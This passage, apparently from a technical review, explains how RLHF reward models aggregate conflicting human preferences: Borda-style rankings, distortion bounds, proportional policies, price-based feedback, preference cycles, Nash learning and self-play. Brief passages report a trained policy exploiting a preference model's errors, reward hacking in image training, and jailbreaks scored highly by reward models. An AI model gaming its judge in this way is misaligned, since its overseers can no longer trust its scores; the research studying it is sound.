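Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. The range is wide when judgements conflict for reasons missing from the model's input. The researchers then used the first percentile of each range as the reply's score, so a reply scored well only if it was acceptable under nearly every interpretation of the labels. With the better of their two designs, the share of jailbreaks in which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%. These figures measure how reward models rank existing replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot trained on the scores would resist jailbreaks equally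 well.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

When judges disagree, a single score for each reply has to combine their views. The Bradley-Terry fit does this with a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. An option's *Borda score* is its average probability of beating the other options. If judges compare every pair equally often and each reply gets its own freely adjustable score, the fitted scores rank the replies as their Borda scores do.

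Fitting the scores makes each reply's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. Individual predictions can still be wrong, because when judges compare several pairs, there are too few scores to match every actual win rate. If each reply is also counted as tying with itself, all replies are compared against the same set, and a reply's average predicted win rate against that set always rises with its score. The reply with the higher Borda score must therefore also have the higher fitted score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between the averages to Ernst Zermelo's work in 1929, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to hidden context in preference training.

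The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. If 60% of judges rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the majority's favourite is A but the Borda winner is B.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would score higher than B.

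The result therefore depends on which replies developers happen to sample. If the pool contained three more replies that were almost identical to A, and judges were indifferent among the four, A's Borda score would be 54% and B's 52%. This is a realistic problem because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies when the pool contains many similar ones, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity.

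Judges could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 40% and A would win. A routine step in preparing the data can also put A ahead of B. Some developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a single majority vote before fitting the reward model, which then ranks replies by how many pairs they win.

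Real reward models can't adjust each reply's score independently, and this can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one reply above another that every judge prefers. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so more numerous comparisons that push the weights the other way can outweigh a unanimous preference on one pair.

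### When the Borda order matches average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues use college advice to show how the rule can harm a minority. A company asks customers whether its chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while students who need the grant may never learn how they could afford college.

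If every judge has a strict ranking, a reply's Borda score is its average position in those rankings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply at the bottom of someone's ranking therefore counts the same whether it is a mild annoyance or a disaster. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a rule giving full weight to extreme preferences may cater to the people who hold them.

The Borda order matches the order of average utility when judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, with some weak restrictions on its shape. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition. The filing deadline example does not, because the deadline matters a great deal to one identifiable group. The researchers also construct a case in which the majority picks the reply with higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted scores still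 rank the replies differently. And they prove that when each judge simply picks the better option, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

### How much average welfare can be lost

An impossibility proof doesn't show how large the loss is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by *distortion*, the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows Bradley-Terry individually, choosing A over B with probability

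σ( k × (utility of A − utility of B) )

Here k measures how reliably choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) They allow unlimited data. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is close to k/2 when k is large.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons split evenly between any two replies. Take k = 5 and suppose that about 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks the special reply, and the second picks it about 38% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other replies also split evenly among themselves. The special reply has an average utility of 0.20 and the others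 0.08, but the data don't show which reply is special. A method can only guess, and with many replies it will almost always guess wrong.

The loss also has an upper bound. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is k/4. A straight line from there to the point on the curve at the largest possible difference in utility has a slope of σ(k) − 1/2. Gölz and colleagues use these two lines to bound the win rates, and the ratio of the slopes is the formula above. Standard RLHF without a KL limit picks the Borda winner. Its proof has to use the bounds on the win rates twice, so its guaranteed bound on the loss is the square of the formula.

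| k | Chance of choosing the better reply when utilities are 1 and 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Ceiling for standard RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column is an upper bound on RLHF's worst case, which may be lower. For large k, the true worst case is at least about k, or twice the best possible. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which trains a policy to do at least as well as every other permitted policy in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee.

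RLHF's worst case becomes much worse when the policy can move only so far from the reference policy, and distortion can then grow exponentially in k. Suppose judges compare nearly everything with a popular reply C and hardly ever compare A with B. The reward model fits the comparisons with C and gets the order of A and B wrong. If the reference policy almost never writes C, the limit prevents the new policy from writing it often, so the new policy must choose between A and B using the wrong order. In this example, judges see pairs that differ sharply from what the reference policy writes. Developers often draw pairs from the reference policy instead, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

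These are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't predict the loss for a real chatbot. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the loss can be much smaller when the system knows something about its users. The method takes a list of possibly overlapping groups and learns one policy whose responses can depend on a user's groups. It extends the best possible guarantee to every listed group at once. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, that group's loss almost disappears.

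Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare using other people's ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires information about which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. It would help the tenants only if the chatbot could identify who already knew the deadline.

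Collecting slightly more data from each judge can also reduce the loss of information. With only one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split into halves with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of judge, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as favouring a reply worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The time a judge takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

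### Giving each group its share

When judges differ, a policy can be held to standards other than average welfare. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want it to reflect how many people favour each answer. If slightly more than half the judges prefer A to B, both RLHF and Nash learning, without a KL penalty, choose A every time. A tiny shift in opinion would make them choose B every time instead.

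The KL penalty softens this. With β at 0.1, a split of 51 to 49 multiplies the odds of A by only about 1.5. With β at 1 and a reference policy that writes both replies equally often, RLHF would reproduce the split exactly. But this match is a by-product of the chosen penalty and doesn't carry over to larger sets of replies.

Kim and colleagues require each reply's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of judges who rank it first. A fraction of 1 would be perfect proportionality, which a system could achieve by picking a judge at random and giving that judge's favourite reply. Pairwise data isn't enough to achieve perfect proportionality in general. If half the judges rank the replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but B is then the favourite of half the judges instead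 of none.

The method works out what share of the population each group could make up, given the comparisons, and builds a policy from that set of possible shares. The policy also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so no group can guarantee that its favourite reply is chosen unless it includes everyone. A developer can adjust the method to give more weight to a reply that beats each of the others by majority vote.

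Proportionality is attractive for matters of taste or political opinion, but it reflects only how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it. A proportional policy would send the 100 tenants the short reply 60% of the time, for an expected total of −84 compared with always including the deadline. That is better than the −140 from always sending the short reply, but still worse than ignoring the majority and always including the deadline.

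### Asking how much better

The most direct way to find out how strongly judges prefer one reply to another is to ask them. This is called *cardinal* feedback, while a plain comparison gives *ordinal* feedback. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers still saw both replies together, so they kept the context that makes comparing easier than scoring. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer.

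In one pair, the better reply explained common data structures and the worse one was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The difference between them was 6.34 on the dataset's scale. In another pair, both replies explained the term "nuclear family", but one was a little more formal and informative, and the difference was 0.13. An ordinary preference dataset would record one win for each pair.

Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that the gap between the two implied scores had to match the stated price. They tested this first on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. Training on prices favoured the better model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for standard DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and standard DPO 33%.

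Training a full 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the prices produced less clear gains. On held-out pairs, the price-trained and DPO-trained models favoured the preferred reply about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each pair by its price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better where the replies differed mainly in style. This is the pattern one would expect if prices direct training towards important improvements, but the differences are modest, and the test partly uses the same kind of price that the price-based method learned from.

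Prices are also imperfect measures, because nobody actually paid and a dollar means different things to different people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by the spread of that labeller's answers. This puts everyone on a common scale but also erases any real difference in how much labellers care overall, which is what matters for the tenants. If each tenant judged only this pair, rescaling each person's answers could make a loss of 5 look no larger than a gain of 1.

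### Whether judges are better at comparing

Developers accept the missing information because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than absolute scores. Zhao and colleagues' results with art experts supported this expectation, but those in *Peering Through Preferences* were more ambiguous.

AI judges usually do better when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time. *MENLO* (2025) had them judge how natural replies sounded in 47 languages. Showing the judge two replies at once improved its choice of the better one by up to 18%, and its grades by up to 12.4% on a standard accuracy measure. The judge had a detailed grading rubric in both settings. Adding worked examples to one-at-a-time scoring closed only part of the gap. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites findings that comparing essays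 in pairs also brought AI grades markedly closer to human ones.

Comparisons can also cancel a bias that affects both replies. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), AI judges' absolute scores shifted considerably with the language of the reply, but their accuracy at picking the better of two replies changed little. Among general-purpose models acting as judges, that accuracy varied by at most about 5 percentage points across English, Russian and Italian, but some dedicated reward models were 7 or 8 points less accurate in Italian than in English.

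A judge who must pick a winner will pick one even when two replies are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models evaluate pairs of replies repeatedly. When they scored the replies separately, the average difference was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model scored one set of replies significantly higher. When asked to compare the replies, the models still named winners, and often changed their choice when asked again. If developers ask many times, the win rate for such a pair averages out near 50%, which accurately records a tie, but if they ask only once, the dataset contains a win that looks the same as any other.

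### When an order is enough

Some tasks, such as picking the best of several finished replies for one tenant, don't need much of what a comparison omits. The strength of a preference matters when improving one reply makes another worse, or when a reply that helps one person harms another. Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment supports this defence of comparisons as well as their own argument, because standard DPO favoured the better model in five out of six cases without any information about strength. The experiment also used small sets of prompts chosen so that the two models differed, and many practical choices are easier than that.

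A ranking of replies is much less useful when the system has to judge a single reply. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of marking a student's work against a rubric. A marker who knows only that one proof is better than another cannot tell how many marks either deserves, and the better proof may still be wrong.

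## Optimising the comparison itself when preferences form cycles

A group's majority preferences may form a cycle even when each member ranks the options consistently. Suppose three housing advisers compare three new replies to the tenant. Reply A sets out the law in full, B is brief, and C is the most likely to keep the landlord friendly. From best to worst, the first adviser ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same three rankings.

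No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the advisers split two to one each time.

Cycles can also appear when everyone agrees how good each output is. In another example from Munos and colleagues, each output has a quality from 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. One policy produces outputs of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second produces 1, 6 and 8, and a third produces 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. All three have an average quality of 5. The cycle arises only because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so a cycle between policies isn't always a sign of complicated human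 values.

### The comparison as a game

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano proposes treating the comparison as the payoff of a game. Two players each choose a reply, a judge picks the better one, and one player's win is the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*. A player may also choose at random according to fixed probabilities, and a set of such probabilities is simply a policy. Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that a reply drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π′. The minimax equilibrium is then

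π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

In words, it is the policy with the highest win rate against its own toughest opponent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. Because both players have the same options, this policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

Suppose a larger group of judges compares the tenant's three replies, with these win rates:

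| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 40% | 0.65 |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 0.35 |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 0.50 |

Fitted Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda order, with A at about 0.42, C at 0 and B at about −0.42. They predict the wrong winner for two of the three pairs, ranking A above C and C above B. A policy that maximises the score always sends A, and an opponent who always sends C beats it 60% of the time.

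We can find the equilibrium from each pair's margin, measured in percentage points above an even split. A leads B by 40, B leads C by 10, and C leads A by 10. If the policy sends A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, an opponent who always sends A gains 40b and loses 10c. An opponent who always sends B gains 10c and loses 40a. Neither opponent should gain overall, and setting both totals to zero gives c = 4b and c = 4a. The probabilities are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

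C gets most of the weight even though its record is only average. Only B beats C, and an opponent who relies on B risks facing A, which beats B nine times out of ten.

The equilibrium ties with the policy that always sends A, because A is one of the replies in the equilibrium. Against an opponent who picks among the three replies at random, always sending A wins 60% of the time and the equilibrium wins 50%. The equilibrium protects against the worst opponent, but that protection is less useful if nobody is choosing replies to beat the chatbot.

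### Christiano's defence, tested

Christiano thinks that if preferences come as comparisons, the minimax equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible, though he adds that even this one might not be. His main argument is that the equilibrium contains only replies that nothing "reliably outperforms". If x is one of its replies and y is any alternative, there is some plausible reply z against which x does better than y. Otherwise, y would do better than x against everything, including the equilibrium. Since x ties with the equilibrium, y would then beat it, which no reply can do.

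This is a weak guarantee. In the example, the policy sends B one time in six, although 90% of judges prefer A to B. B passes Christiano's test because it beats C 60% of the time, while A beats C only 40%. That advantage may not matter to a tenant who receives B and has no interest in C.

The equilibrium policy randomises because any fixed reply in a cycle loses to another. Munos and colleagues see this as a way to reflect a divided population. They consider three types of judge, each with one firm preference, whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the three replies with those same probabilities. A reward-maximising policy always gives the same reply, and it switches entirely to another if the 32% group grows slightly larger than the others. But the equilibrium policy's smoother behaviour depends on the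 cycle. Kim and colleagues showed that with only two replies, it also always gives the one that a bare majority prefers.

Kim and colleagues also list monotonicity as a property the equilibrium lacks, so a reply can become less likely when judges start to like it more. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. A's probability in the equilibrium is 25%. If a tenth of the judges then move A above B in their rankings and change nothing else, A beats B 80% of the time, but its equilibrium probability falls to 20%. Under the Borda rule, moving a reply up in some judges' rankings never makes it less likely to be chosen.

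The equilibrium, however, handles near-identical replies much better than a fitted score does. If the pool in the 90-60-60 example contained five copies of C instead of one, B would have the highest Borda score, at 0.52, so reward maximisation would switch from A to B. The equilibrium would still give A and B a probability of one sixth each and split the remaining two thirds among the copies of C.

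The most serious objection is that counting wins still ignores how much is at stake. Sixty of the 100 tenants preferred the short reply, which leaves out the filing deadline, so at equilibrium the model always sends it, although the other 40 lose far more than the 60 gain. The short reply also passes Christiano's test. Christiano accepts this loss of information for most of the uses he has in mind, but his scheme also allows a graded comparison that gives a larger number for a clearer win. If the payoff were the average benefit to the tenants, the model would always include the deadline at equilibrium. In general, if the payoff is the difference between two replies' values, finding the equilibrium is the same as maximising value.

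### Playing against oneself

A developer can't list every possible reply and solve for the equilibrium, so training has to approximate it from samples. The simplest method trains the policy against itself. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPO). The policy produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's reward is the share of the others it beats. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of outputs with high rewards.

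This reward changes as the policy does, unlike a fixed reward model's score. In the 90-60-60 example, suppose the policy starts by writing all three replies equally often. A then wins 60% of the time against the policy's own output, C wins 50% and B 40%, so training favours A. By the time the policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 57%, A 53% and B 19%, and training has begun to favour C.

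Earlier methods for such games usually trained two policies against each other, which took a lot of computation and was often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy is enough. If two copies start out identical and use the same learning rule, they make the same updates and stay identical, so the second isn't needed. If the learning rule is of a standard type whose average regret shrinks to zero, the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium. When one policy clearly beats every other, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

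Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, but not on language models. In one test, three groups each had consistent preferences over three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly across a range of group sizes, while a policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option, far from the equilibrium. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane that the judge divided into wedges. Each wedge lost to the one in front of it, so no single direction could win, and within a wedge the judge preferred positions further out. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles at a radius of about 10.

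They also tried tasks without cycles. When the judge preferred the attempt with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method, even though that method updated its reward model continually. When they flipped some of the judgements at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out some of the noise by pooling many judgements, while SPO used each judgement directly. In a further task, the judge rewarded progress in the first three quarters of an attempt but set a limit on the last quarter. SPO learned to exploit the early freedom, and the reward-model method often failed to. That reward model scored each step without information on how far along the attempt was in its history of rewards, so the failures reflect a limit of that design as much as of rewards in general.

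### Stopping the policy from chasing itself

When preferences form cycles, SPO's guarantee covers the average of all the policies from training, not the last one, which can keep moving from A to C to B and back to A. For a large language model, storing every past version and choosing among them at random would be impractical. In their robot experiments, Swamy and colleagues instead kept the single policy that did best on validation data.

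Munos and colleagues developed *Nash learning from human feedback* to address this problem. They train a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two replies and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Because its input includes both replies, it can represent a cycle. In principle, it also learns the same probabilities whichever pairs judges compare. Bradley-Terry scores depend on the choice of pairs, so developers may have to refit a reward model from scratch after each round of training, whereas they can keep adding data to a preference model. With limited data, the preference model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar replies.

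Their objective charges both players for moving away from the reference policy μ:

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty, and the game has exactly one equilibrium whenever τ is positive. In the 90-60-60 example, if τ is 0.1 and the reference policy produces each reply equally often, the equilibrium is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C.

The training algorithm, *Nash-MD*, repeats four steps.

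1. The current policy writes a reply to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's reply wins.
4. Training makes that reply more likely if its probability of winning, less one half and the KL charge, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The blend keeps pulling the opponent back towards a fixed policy, which damps the cycling. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest version itself approaches the equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. Their language-model experiments used 10,000 steps and a τ of 0.008, which gives a bound of 12.5. That is too loose to be reassuring, and the proof doesn't cover neural networks anyway, so the practical case for the method depends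 on the experimental results.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,820 human comparisons. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model that played no part in training, compared each pair of policies on 2,000 pairs of summaries. The best Nash-MD policy was trained against a blended opponent in which the reference policy had a weight of 12.5%. It beat a policy trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2 points. A policy trained by pure self-play beat the same RLHF policy 48.9% of the time, roughly a tie.

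Training against the unchanging reference policy worked badly. The resulting policy beat the reference 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF policy only 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors about that one opponent. NVIDIA's recent recipe, which compares every reply with a fixed one from Gemma 4, could carry a similar risk, though a strong outside model is harder to beat than an early version of the policy itself.

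The 59.8% win rate is modest evidence for Nash learning. It comes from the best of six blends, and the other five won between 28% and 56% against RLHF. The two approaches also used different judge models and different KL penalties. On its own training objective, which includes the KL penalty, the same Nash-MD policy led RLHF by 76.9% to 23.1%, so part of its lead did not carry over to an outside judge. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was meant to show how the method works, not that it is superior.

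### A position instead of a score

A preference model that reads replies in pairs needs 120 readings to compare 16 replies with one another, while a reward model needs only 16. The pairwise model's answer can also change when the two replies swap places in the prompt. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with its *General Preference Model*, which reads each reply once and gives it a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score.

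With two numbers per reply, the vector is a point on a plane. The log-odds that reply i beats reply j are

v_i1 × v_j2 − v_i2 × v_j1

Swapping i and j only changes the sign, so the order of presentation can't matter. If all the points lie on a circle around the origin, the formula depends on the angle from one point to the other. Three replies spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the points lie on a straight line. If the second number is 1 for every reply, for example, the formula reduces to v_i1 − v_j1, the difference between the two replies' scores.

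One pair of numbers can represent any set of win rates among three replies, including the 90-60-60 example. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among any finite set of replies. They used between two and eight numbers, with weights that depend on the prompt, so honesty, for example, could matter more for one question than another.

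Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates replies on several qualities. In one of their four datasets, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four, while a Bradley-Terry model managed between 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but any ranking must get at least one link of a three-way cycle wrong, so even the best ranking could predict only 67% of the comparisons correctly if the links are equally common.

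The model also beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the right reply. The average rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures are for the vector length that scored best on RewardBench, though every length tested beat Bradley-Terry on average. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, and a model that gives each reply a single score could in principle get them all right. The improvement suggests that vectors are easier to fit, especially for a small model, but it isn't evidence that the data contain cycles.

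The effect on a trained chatbot was mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, raising the average log-odds of each reply beating others from the same policy. They compared its answers with GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also reports a win rate adjusted for length because AI judges tend to favour long answers.

| Judge used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in tokens |
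|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, single score | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| 2 billion parameters, vectors | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| 8 billion parameters, single score | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| 8 billion parameters, vectors | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The vectors raised the plain win rate but lowered the adjusted one. Answers became 20% longer with the smaller judge and 65% longer with the larger one. A second training method produced the same pattern after three rounds. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers.

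### Win rate without a cycle

Win rate and average score can favour different policies even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three possible replies: a weak one that scores 0, a good one that scores ln 2 (about 0.69) and an excellent one that scores ln 9 (about 2.20). If the policy can choose freely, always writing the excellent reply is best on both measures. But suppose the policy must write the weak reply twice as often as the excellent one. A strong KL penalty might nearly force this ratio. Mixing the two replies this way gives an average score of 0.73, which is higher than always writing the good reply. But the good reply beats the mixture 50 times in 99, because two-thirds of the mixture's replies are weak.

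That margin is tiny, but win rate and average score can disagree by much more. If the good reply scored 2 and the excellent one 9, the mixture would average 3 and still lose to the good reply 59% of the time. Win rate favours replies that are slightly better most of the time, even when the alternative is occasionally so much better that its average score is higher. Neither measure necessarily tracks benefit to users.

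Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate is usually the better objective for open-ended tasks. Developers use comparisons both to train reward models and to judge chatbots, so it isn't clear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the replies. They study a system that draws N replies from a reference policy and returns the one its reward model scores highest. Its win rate is the chance that this reply beats a new one from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half. They assume that replies have a true order, so their analysis doesn't cover cycles.

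With a perfect reward model and no ties, this win rate is N / (N + 1), or 67% for two replies and 94% for sixteen. Sriraman and Block show that even with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N is as good as any method can be if the model rarely misorders two typical replies and the developer chooses N well. Earlier theory, which measured success by expected reward, had found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block also show that an earlier remedy, which uses a chi-squared penalty, can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their method.

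Choosing N well matters because a large N makes the system more likely to return a reply that the reward model has misjudged, even if such errors are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are poor but get the reward model's top score. The model still orders about 98% of random pairs correctly. The chance that at least one draw is such a reply, which the system then returns, is 15% with 16 draws and 92% with 256. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that limits how far the system can favour replies that are rare under the reference policy, and they prove that its performance doesn't decay as N grows. They also concede that a reward model can order most pairs correctly and still lead to a low expected reward.

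*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends the game from text to images, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL to win comparisons against their own previous versions. The loss resembles DPO's, but it measures changes in the policy relative to both the original model and the previous version. Staying near the original limits reward hacking, and staying near the previous version keeps the updates stable. Hu and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing preference methods. However, their method trains on fresh images from the current model, while the standard image version of DPO uses a fixed dataset. That difference alone could improve results, even if people's preferences about images don't form cycles.

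### How common cycles are

The claim that cycles are common is not based on counts of them. Swamy and colleagues say that cycles occur frequently when developers combine people's judgements, citing older work in psychology and social choice. However, they designed the cycles in their own experiments, as did Zhang and colleagues. Munos and colleagues say that researchers have long studied whether individuals have cyclic preferences.

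Ordinary preference data can't show whether people's preferences form cycles. In a typical dataset each reply appears in only one comparison, so no three replies are all compared with one another. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several replies at once, but a ranking can't contain a cycle, so only disagreements between contractors could have revealed one.

Cycles can also appear by chance. If three replies are equally good and a judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Munos and colleagues' results appear to include such a cycle. One of their averaged policies beat the RLHF policy 51.0% of the time, the RLHF policy beat self-play 51.1%, and self-play beat the averaged policy 51.2%. All three leads are within the margin of error. To show that a cycle with 60% majorities is real, a developer would need roughly 100 judgements of each pair,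 or 300 for one set of three replies.

If every judge ranked three replies completely at random, three judges would produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time and a very large group about 8.8% of the time. Judges who share standards would usually produce fewer. Disagreement alone can't produce the strongest cycles. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if every judge is consistent, the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. The rates in the 90-60-60 example add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of the judges would have to have cyclic preferences themselves, through carelessness or otherwise.

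Accuracy on held-out data gives indirect evidence of how common cycles are. In the summarisation experiment, the preference model agreed with human judges about 78% of the time and a reward model of the same size about 76%. If cycles were widespread in those comparisons, the preference model, which can represent them, should have had a larger lead. But the test set contained only comparisons that judges were confident about, where cycles are probably least common.

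### Whether the gains justify the cost

If one reply beats every other by majority vote, there is no cycle at the top, and the equilibrium without a KL penalty always picks that reply. A fitted score may favour another reply, because the Borda winner can be different. The equilibrium therefore follows a different voting rule from the fitted score even when preferences have a clear order. Gölz and colleagues proved that the equilibrium has the best worst-case guarantee on average welfare, and this result doesn't depend on cycles either. These are stronger reasons to optimise the comparison directly than cycles, because nobody has established how often cycles occur.

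The amount of extra computation depends on what a developer already does. Swamy and colleagues note that a win rate needs at least two replies to every prompt, whereas a reward model can score one. Their robots could reuse a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts as opponents, but a chatbot can't do the same because replies to different prompts can't be compared with each other. Many reinforcement learning methods for chatbots already draw several replies per prompt, though, and NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2 already compared every pair of them. Using the share of wins as the reward then adds almost no computation. A developer with a working reward model would have to run many more judge calls, and the published evidence for doing so is a 60% win rate on one summarisation task and a chatbot whose higher win rate came with longer answers.

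## Approval of each action versus the sum of future rewards

A chatbot that handles a tenant's case for several weeks has a harder job than one that answers a single question, because the value of a letter it writes today depends on what happens afterwards. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes letting the overseer judge that value. The system estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

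The overseer rarely has to give these ratings. In one version, the system predicts what number from 0 to 1 he would choose if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. If s is the situation and a is an action, the system picks the action that maximises

E[ approval(s, a) ]

where E means the expected value. A system that maximises return instead picks the action that maximises

Q*(s, a) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

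Here r_0 is the reward for the action itself, and r_1, r_2 and so on are the rewards for later steps, assuming the system acts as well as possible from then on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Q* is the *optimal action-value function*. The approval formula has no terms for later steps. Developers can therefore use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with approval as the reward and γ set to 0, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

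### Where the foresight comes from

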